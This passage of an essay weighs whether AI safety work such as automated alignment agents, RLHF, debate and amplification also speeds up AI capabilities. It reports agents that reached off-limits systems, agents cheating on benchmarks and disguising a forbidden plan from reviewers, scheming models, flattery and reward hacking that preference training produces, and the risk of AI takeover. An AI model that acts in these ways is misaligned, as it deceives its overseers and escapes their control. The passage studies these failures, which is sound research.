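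Pausing is also a more direct way to gain late time. In the numerical example, 25 extra days in the late period would be worth about 14 units, roughly a quarter of what the technique gained, without the loss of an early year. This assumes that one company's pause would delay dangerous AI everywhere, which it won't if a competitor is close behind. OpenAI also reported that pausing came at great cost and delayed its research, and the monitoring it added takes about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors. If developers would reliably pause when their models became dangerous, there would be less reason to speed up AI early to slow it down later. OpenAI paused twice, but both times only after its agents had reached systems meant to be off limits.

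## Speeding up the capabilities that safety research needs

Another argument for certain capability gains, besides the overhang argument about when they would otherwise arrive, is that safety researchers could use them. *LLMs for Alignment Research* says that chatbots help with programming, where a user can keep pointing out mistakes until the code works, but produce "garbage" on technical safety questions. If AI mainly helps with research whose results are easy to check, safety may fall further behind. The essay therefore argues that companies should make their models more useful for safety research than for capability research.

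The skills that people most often propose to improve are philosophy, strategic judgement and reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. Philosophy and strategy are harder to classify as safety skills or general capabilities than the two examples given by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It treats writing Python code as a general capability, and says that skill with TransformerLens, a software tool for studying the inside of language models, would mostly help safety research.

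According to *AI Tools for Existential Security*, even a small speed-up could be crucial if it changes the order in which helpful and dangerous abilities arrive. Suppose AI will be able to do most safety research in month 36, but will reach a dangerous milestone, such as the ability to escape human control, in month 34. A project brings the research ability forward by six months, to month 30. Half of that speed-up spills over into other abilities, so the dangerous milestone comes three months sooner, in month 31. Safety researchers now get one month of AI help before the dangerous milestone instead of none. If more than two-thirds of the speed-up had spilled over, the dangerous milestone would still have come first.

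### Handing over to the weakest AI that can do the work

The most detailed proposal is Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026). They expect developers may eventually have to leave nearly all safety work to AI, including building and aligning its successors and deciding strategy. If so, they want developers to hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the work requires, and no more intelligent than the best human experts. Weaker models are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing their own aims. Greenblatt and Stastny think such models would still be fast enough, since they might run more than 30 times faster than people.

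AI may be slow to reach that minimum because companies concentrate on skills they can measure and sell. Greenblatt and Stastny think that good judgement on questions with poor feedback brings little short-term profit. A company might train heavily on easy tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Its AI could then be far more capable than safety work requires by the time it can do that work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to be able to fully automate safety research earlier, relative to more dangerous milestones.

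The proposed methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could train models on forecasting, or on games that require decisions under deep uncertainty, because these use similar skills and a computer can score the results. They could also pay experts for a lot of feedback and run experiments to see which kinds of training transfer. To test a trained model, they could give it the questions behind unpublished research at organisations such as MIRI and see whether it reproduces or improves on the findings.

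In this proposal, Greenblatt and Stastny assume that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of the model's behaviour misleading. They want to improve narrow skills, and warn that making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable even with narrow skills. They offer the plan mainly for developers in a hurry, and would much prefer more time.

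Time pressure could make the case for an early handover quite strong. One forum contributor imagines a responsible company whose rival is three months from runaway AI progress, while the safety breakthroughs the company needs would take people 25 to 125 years. People would need 100 to 500 times as long as the company has, and AI that has to wait for them to understand each step would get less done. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, after a good handover, a lead of about a month would give AI a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But they are very unsure how to estimate beforehand whether a handover would go well.

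They also acknowledge that there may be no AI that is both weak enough to trust and skilled enough to help. Safety research might require learning from limited data as efficiently as the best human experts do. A model that could do this would have far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman. They guess that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident, and the plan looks much less attractive if they're wrong.

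### Strategic judgement

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) hopes that AI will help arrange a pause. A model with good strategic judgement might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, is too dangerous because the model isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It could then advise people and help them agree on a global halt.

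Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy, so that aligned models could help align the next generation, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy has some of the same problems, since reality provides little feedback and training depends on human judgement. Dai still expects it to be easier than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AI can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

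This approach is for people who are fairly confident that AI near human level will be aligned, but worry about what comes after. If that AI isn't aligned, being better at strategy could help it take over. Dai also thinks it is better for AI to give advice than to refuse to do capability research, because a company can treat refusal as a fault and train it away.

A company might do the same to unwelcome advice. Commenters on Dai's post worry that developers will train models to play down the risks of building more capable AI. Greenblatt and Stastny see a similar problem, since a model with good judgement may say that its developer is being reckless. Another commenter points out that many people already have the judgement Dai wants from AI but can't coordinate the world, and fears that AI would gain the influence to do so only by taking over.

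Several commenters expect strategic skill to improve along with general capability, which would make a special effort to improve it unnecessary. Another suggestion is to build AI tools that help groups of people think strategically, which might leave less of that skill in an AI that could misuse it. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends that governments promote helpful capabilities and restrict only the most dangerous ones. It argues that this would help human decision-makers keep up with rapid change, and that companies would accept it more readily than a blanket ban.

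### Whether the skills can be separated

A critic of these proposals argues in an online forum post that capability research needs the same skills. Today's models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, which holds back both kinds of research. The critic grants that alignment probably needs more conceptual breakthroughs than capability research does, and that a skill as narrow as philosophy would do less to speed up AI. But the critic doubts that anyone can train philosophical reasoning without also improving reasoning about messy questions in general.

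There is some evidence for this. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and chain-of-thought prompting led to reasoning models. Greenblatt and Stastny's methods also depend on transfer, since they hope practice at forecasting will improve judgement about AI safety. If it does, it will probably also improve judgement about which AI design to try next. The critic would reconsider given examples of a narrow skill that improved without any method that others could apply more widely.

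The critic's next objection is that the project leaves less time for work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. In the earlier example, a treaty that takes 33 months to negotiate would have been ready just before the dangerous milestone in month 34. The project moves the milestone to month 31, so the treaty comes too late. The treaty is ready in time only if no more than a sixth of the speed-up spills over, whereas AI help with safety research arrives before the milestone if less than two-thirds does. If the spillover is between those two figures, the world gets the AI help in time but not the treaty.

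Some people answer that a small safety project can hardly speed up AI, because companies already spend billions on capability and have taken all the easy gains. The critic replies that this is inconsistent, because if the skill is easy to improve due to companies neglecting it, and capability research needs the same skill, then companies have missed at least one easy gain. Supporters can still say that the overlap is small, but they then have to estimate how small. Greenblatt and Stastny avoid the inconsistency by admitting that their plan might speed up AI somewhat.

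The critic also expects companies to develop these skills by the time they matter most, either through general progress or by training models in research judgement. That would make the proposals both less useful and less harmful, because companies would have developed the skills anyway.

### Skill and trust

Handing safety research over to AI requires AI that is both skilled and trustworthy, and the obstacle may be trustworthiness rather than skill. The critic doubts that we would trust even a skilled AI with this research, because current models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and more intensive training may cause worse faults. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be skilled enough in time and, independently, a 30% chance that it will be trustworthy enough. The chance of both is 24%. Increasing the chance of sufficient skill to 90% would raise the chance of both to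 27%, while increasing the chance of sufficient trustworthiness to 40% would raise it to 32%.

With those numbers, the critic is right to recommend working on alignment directly, unless skill is much easier to improve. Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They think most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from scheming. On the default path, they attribute somewhat more of the risk to AI that isn't aligned, wise or competent enough for the job, even if it isn't scheming.

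The critic argues that speeding up these skills is an unnecessary risk when other projects, such as making models less aware of being in a test, look equally promising. The critic doesn't claim that it would do more harm than good, but thinks people who go ahead anyway should invite criticism and decide in advance what they will do with dangerous results.

### Automated alignment researchers

Some AI agents can already do safety research when the results are easy to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models with about 30 minutes of training each,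 and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. (Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme while doing the study, and the company says it wants automation to help safety research keep pace.)

The score for each safety benchmark was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

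A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5 because it closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. If the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving performance on only the easiest one.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the fault in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

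Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted 30 ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run of five agents cost up to $960 before hardware, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

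In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%. The training used only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose the data. Results also don't always carry over to commercial models. In an earlier Anthropic trial, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents' best method did not significantly improve one.

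The 2026 study shows that AI can help with safety research without anyone first making it better at philosophy. It is weaker evidence about the research Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, because the agents worked only on faults with established tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on tasks people can't easily supervise, AI may produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody detects, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model.

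Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

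### Would the agents speed up capability research as much?

Very little in the agents' procedure is specific to safety. A company could replace the deception benchmarks with mathematics tests and have the same agents look for methods that raise those scores. The study's capability check covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but it rejected only methods that made a model clearly worse. A method that made the model much more capable would have passed, so the check limited the alignment tax but not the capability externality.

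Chen and colleagues worry that capability may improve faster than alignment, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The most serious alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. One forum contributor expects the reverse, because once AI can do any task that takes hours, capability researchers will have to test it on tasks that take months, while many areas of alignment research can still use short ones. Both could be right about different problems, and the study had no capability arm for comparison.

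In a useful experiment, researchers would give the same agents equal time and hardware on matched safety and capability problems, and measure how much the agents speed up each kind of research. Some of the problems should have solutions that are hard to check, with unpublished results from both fields as the reference answers. The researchers would then train the agents in a skill such as philosophical reasoning and repeat the measurement, because the proposals are about the effect of adding that skill.

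Suppose the added skill speeds up safety research by a fraction *a* and progress towards dangerous AI by a fraction *b*. The amount of safety research done before dangerous AI arrives is then multiplied by

(1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 20%, the amount of safety research grows by 25%, but treaties and other work that AI can't speed up lose about 17% of their time. If both are 50%, the amount of safety research doesn't change and the other work loses a third of its time, so equal acceleration is a loss overall. An experiment that found a large *a* and a *b* close to zero would provide the kind of example the critic asked for.

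## Reinforcement learning from human feedback under these tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as a safety project and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. The tests can give different results for the researchers who first got it working around 2017 and for those who improve it now.

### The three steps

1. Collect comparisons. People see two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the best.
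2. Fit a reward model. This second model gives every output a score, and developers adjust it until the scores predict people's choices.
3. Optimise against the reward model. The original model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

If two outputs have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

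e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the quantity they maximise is

*r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *π* is the probability that the trained model gives a particular output, *ρ* is the probability that the original model would have given it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the trained model could drift to strange outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, which the reward model would score very inaccurately.

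Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an early version of this method on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People could recognise a good backflip even though nobody knew how to write a formula that rewarded one. The human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, which was little enough work to make the method practical.

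### What its developers wanted

Christiano says most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. Debate and iterated amplification also require a model to learn from expensive judgements, so he wanted to get a simple version of this working first.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to language models and wrote that the work mattered for both capability and safety. They expected it to improve capability on tasks such as dialogue, where success is hard to define without human judgment. They also called it a step towards safety methods like debate and amplification, in which people and models have to communicate in natural language.

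Christiano had hoped to finish a language version by mid-2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year, but he says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

### Two results from 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, then applied the three steps. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

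Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so InstructGPT added about 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models.

The safety gains were more mixed, and much of the improvement was in following instructions. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be toxic, and it was no less biased. It usually followed harmful instructions because the researchers hadn't trained it to refuse them.

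In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. RLHF made the small models worse on ordinary language tests. It improved the 13-billion and 52-billion parameter models on tests without worked examples, and barely changed their results on tests with worked examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code, even though the feedback contained no code.

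An alignment tax in small models became a capability gain in large ones, so a researcher who had tested only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Model size may not fully explain the difference. Bai and colleagues point out that people gave their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better.

### Christiano's defence

In 2023, Christiano defended his early work on RLHF. He argued that fields usually progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating. He added that it is hard to interest people in a sophisticated alignment method if nobody has tried the simple one. He then answered four objections.

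The first objection is that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up its development. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also answered this objection with his comparison to the tax code and his argument about overhangs.

The second is that RLHF hides problems by training away behaviour that looks bad while leaving behaviour that is bad but looks fine. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately use a weak judge, then have a stronger one check for bad behaviour it missed. That produces realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which is the failure they most need to study. He also doubted that leaving visible faults in place would push companies to find deeper solutions, since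 they would probably try cruder fixes first. This is a good answer for researchers, who can choose to look for hidden problems, but it is less reassuring about a company that sees good behaviour and releases its model.

The third objection is that RLHF is less safe than imitation. One critic argued that a model trained only to predict text inherits familiar patterns from the world, while RLHF disturbs those patterns unpredictably and makes the model act more like an agent with goals. Christiano replied that people also have to steer a text predictor towards some result before it does useful work, which brings back most of the same dangers. Another commenter noted that a popular example of RLHF's strange effects in fact came from a model that OpenAI had trained by imitation. Christiano accepted that RLHF has one distinctive danger, which is that a model may seek high ratings by misleading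 its raters. He thought that RLHF was probably no less safe when the two models were equally useful, but he wasn't sure.

The last objection is that RLHF is the first step in an approach that will fail, because people can't control a much more capable AI by judging what it does. Christiano conceded that this would be a powerful argument if it were true, since most of the benefits he claimed wouldn't exist. But he thought most of the difficulties arise only beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. In his view, the existing arguments make it plausible that models will become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, but they can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

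Much of the disagreement about RLHF is over this objection. Someone who gives the approach no chance of working sees no benefit to offset even a small acceleration of capabilities, while someone who gives it a fair chance can accept losing several days.

### Days or weeks

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and credited RLHF with at least half of that.

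Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about investment than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, and partly because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

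That gap would remain no matter how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. They disagree about RLHF because they make different assumptions about how well ChatGPT would have done if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Christiano thinks the effect would have been very similar. Habryka thinks good conversations are hard to produce in quantity, and that imitation gives developers less control over a chatbot's behaviour, including whether it says something scandalous. He called this the likely crux of their disagreement.

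The table shows how much acceleration RLHF would have caused under each estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The 10% is an invented figure to represent Christiano's view that RLHF made little difference.

| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | If the release saved 1–4 weeks | If it saved 8–16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1–3 days | 6–11 days |
| 50% | 4–14 days | 4–8 weeks |

These figures attribute the whole share to RLHF, as if nobody else would have developed it in time. They also cover everyone who worked on it, whereas Christiano's figure of a few days covers only his own work.

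Published comparisons favour RLHF over imitation, but not conclusively. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained only by imitation 73% of the time. However, InstructGPT had the same imitation training plus rankings for another 33,000 prompts, and used about 12 times as much computation. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), found that people preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. But the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human examples for the imitation model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation, and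 that its advantage often grew with model size.

None of these experiments measured whether people would have used an imitation-trained ChatGPT. One commenter suggested that the two methods might differ little in their good answers and more in their bad ones, which matter most to a company deciding whether to launch. Habryka saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. But his evidence that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess, and others blamed the replies on poor training data.

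### Failures that preference training causes

A model trained on people's choices learns whatever makes people choose an answer, including their mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in 2019, when their model learned to summarise by copying whole sentences. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. In a small check, 26 of 30 copied summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. Training had made the model invent fewer facts but introduced another fault, copying, which the labellers rewarded.

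Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave overly cautious replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well for harmlessness. They also warned that training stops penalising a model's errors once those errors become too subtle for people to notice.

Optimisation can turn a slight bias in the raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 55% of the time, and the original model gives each kind equally often. By the formula for the reward model, the flattering answer scores ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points more. The trained model that maximises the penalised reward then gives flattering and accurate answers in the ratio

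(55/45)^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 1, the model flatters 55% of the time, which matches how often raters prefer flattery. If *β* is 0.05, the ratio of flattering to non-flattering answers is about 55 to 1, so the model flatters 98% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that feedback from more users doesn't automatically make a model better aligned. It also shows that another reward signal can restrain flattery, since the earlier version flattered less.

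Raychev and colleagues and *HARVE* both show in 2026 experiments that reward models still make mistakes that training can exploit. The coding agents that cheated on benchmarks are weaker evidence against RLHF, because developers also train such agents on tasks where a program rather than a person gives the reward.

Later training can also reduce some of these faults. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers used it to reduce flattery and reward hacking when they had benchmarks for those faults. Preference training is therefore fairly good at removing faults that raters notice and dislike, but it can strengthen faults that they miss or enjoy.

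### The five tests, in 2017 and now

The 2017 experiments are hard to judge on the first test, correlation with general capability, because Christiano and colleagues measured success by how well the agent did its task, with no separate safety score. By 2022, RLHF was raising large models' scores on ordinary language tests, so it had a capability externality. For new work, the result depends largely on what the feedback rewards. Benchmarks based on user preferences tend to track capability, so a higher user rating is weak evidence of greater safety. A method that reduced flattery without changing a model's knowledge, programming or planning would do much better on this test.

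Basic RLHF does well on the scaling test. Larger language models didn't automatically become better at doing what people asked, and human raters preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Developers now have standard methods for that problem, so the case for further work depends on the failures that remain. Over-optimisation seems to persist when only the chatbot grows, and errors that people can't detect may become more common as models take on harder work. Research on either problem is easier to justify as safety work than another way to make chatbots follow simple instructions.

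RLHF's commercial usefulness changed the most. In 2017, it was used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no commercial use. Ziegler and colleagues later saw uses for the method in dialogue, and by 2022 RLHF was improving a commercial product for a small fraction of the cost of training the underlying model. That made it easy to adopt, which Ouyang and colleagues considered an advantage because developers might not use a safer method with a high alignment tax. It also means that companies will now pay for most improvements, so safety researchers can add more by working on faults that users don't notice or, as with flattery, may like.

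Early RLHF work does less well on the counterfactual test than Christiano's defence suggests. For him, the most compelling argument against its impact is that most follow-up methods worked poorly until models had grown beyond GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. But starting early gave them practical experience, and may have encouraged companies to train on human judgement rather than only on automatic scores. Habryka doubts that others would have developed RLHF soon, since he knew of no capability-focused company with its own RLHF system when ChatGPT appeared, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

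Many companies now work on RLHF, so a method that gets the same result from fewer comparisons would probably appear soon without safety researchers. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF isn't automatically good for safety. He favours work on rare but severe failures, on questions whose answers people can't easily judge, and on cases where a model seems to contain information that its answers leave out. Such work is harder to sell and less likely to happen without safety researchers, so it passes this test more easily than general improvements to RLHF do.

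The overhang argument hardly applied in 2017, because the language models whose unused abilities RLHF would later bring out didn't exist yet. It became relevant after GPT-3. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it favour behaviour it could already produce. For much of the training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and they conjectured that this pattern might mean RLHF was only changing which existing behaviour the model favoured. If so, RLHF mainly brought out existing abilities, and its early use gave people a more accurate idea of what their models could do. Now that RLHF is routine, a further improvement can have the same benefit only if it brings out abilities that existing training has missed and that somebody would otherwise have released abruptly later.

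## Debate and iterated amplification under these tests

Debate and iterated amplification are meant for tasks where RLHF's raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, told Quanta Magazine that it grew out of schemes for breaking hard questions into easier ones. If either method works, developers can supervise models on harder tasks and then train them to do those tasks. Some capability gain is therefore hard to avoid, so judging either method means comparing that gain with the gain in safety.

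### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
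5. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

Copies of the same model can play both sides. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and simply use the model's answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge never has to compare beaches or prices, because each debater picks the point most likely to win. Irving and colleagues hope that one line of argument between strong opponents can stand in for all the arguments the opponents might have made.

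Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which is easy to show for some questions. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number. To expose the false claim, the judge only has to check the addition at each split and whether that last number is prime.

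Irving and colleagues generalise this by proving that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real debaters make mistakes and human judges have biases. But if it held even roughly, the judge would no longer limit how capable a supervised model could become.

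"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The result measures the judge's accuracy with help. It doesn't show that training makes debaters honest, because the researchers decided who would lie.

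### The amplification cycle

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person *H* and the model *X*. The cycle goes as follows:

1. *H* receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the smaller question. *H* repeats this several times.
3. *H* combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
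4. Developers train *X* to give that answer directly, without the person or the other copies.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved *X*.

To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines replies.

At first *X* answers at random, so it can learn only what *H* can do alone. Suppose *H* always asks three smaller questions and there are no mistakes. After one round, *X* matches one person. After two rounds it matches a person with three such helpers, or four people, and after five rounds it matches a team of 121. Mistakes also compound, so if *X* gets each smaller question right 99% of the time, it gets all three right only 97% of the time.

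Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the person. One was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. For 16 shuffles, the program split the question into finding the item's place after eight shuffles and then finding where eight more would move it. Amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. The experiments measured only ability, and Christiano and colleagues say they do not show whether people can split up real tasks in this way.

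### How capability could leak out

Better labels are the most direct way for these methods to increase capability. A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's mistakes, so a method that corrects those mistakes also makes the model more accurate. Labelling may also require less human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which a bounded number of human judgements is enough to supervise computations of any complexity.

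Debate could also improve capability through self-play. Irving and colleagues compare it to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Each debater faces a harder opponent as training goes on, so the model could keep improving without new human examples. But debates are decided by a judge rather than by fixed rules as in Go, so a debater may get better at persuading the judge without getting better at anything else.

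A company could also skip the training and use several copies of a model to answer a customer's question. Amplification assumes that several copies give better answers than one. If a person working with copies of *X* did no better than *X* alone, training *X* on their answers would not improve it, so raising capability is how amplification works rather than a side effect. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement at each step, since even a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy provides a useful training signal. But if every round brought a 10% improvement, ten rounds would make the model about 2.6 times as good.

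### The case for calling it safety work

Christiano and colleagues wanted to supervise tasks that people can't judge for two reasons. It would let AI do new tasks, which is a capability gain, and it would let developers give AI better goals. When developers can't judge what they really want, they tend to train on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. A capable model might raise that number by manipulating or deceiving users.

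How far the second reason excuses the first depends on what developers would otherwise do. Suppose a company wants an AI to design transit systems. If it would otherwise have trained an equally capable model on passengers' ratings, amplification gives the model a better goal and adds no capability. If it had no other way to train such a model, amplification provides both the capability and the goal. In 2018 it was reasonable to expect that companies would train on bad proxies rather than give up a profitable task, but nobody could predict how well those proxies would work.

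Amplification also doesn't guarantee the better goal, since a model might learn to copy good answers without adopting the aims behind them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model as it changes during training.

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures, which would keep the alignment tax low. They admit that training AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous", and they do not guarantee that honest argument will be the best way to win a debate.

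### Experiments with judges

Most early experiments measured whether debate helps a judge, and left the debaters untrained or only lightly optimised. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Two AI debaters who could read the passage argued for opposing answers to a judge who couldn't. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. The researchers assigned the debaters' sides, so they measured the judge's accuracy, not whether a debater would choose to be honest.

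Hiding the passage may explain much of this success, because a debater can win by quoting the right sentence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, but the gap was smaller than on hidden passages. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

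*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) returned to hidden passages and trained the debaters. It compared how often they won with how often the judge was right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers explains that an earlier AI judge had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so they trained a better-calibrated one. With the new judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. This is encouraging for oversight, but the debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the training did little to teach them honesty.

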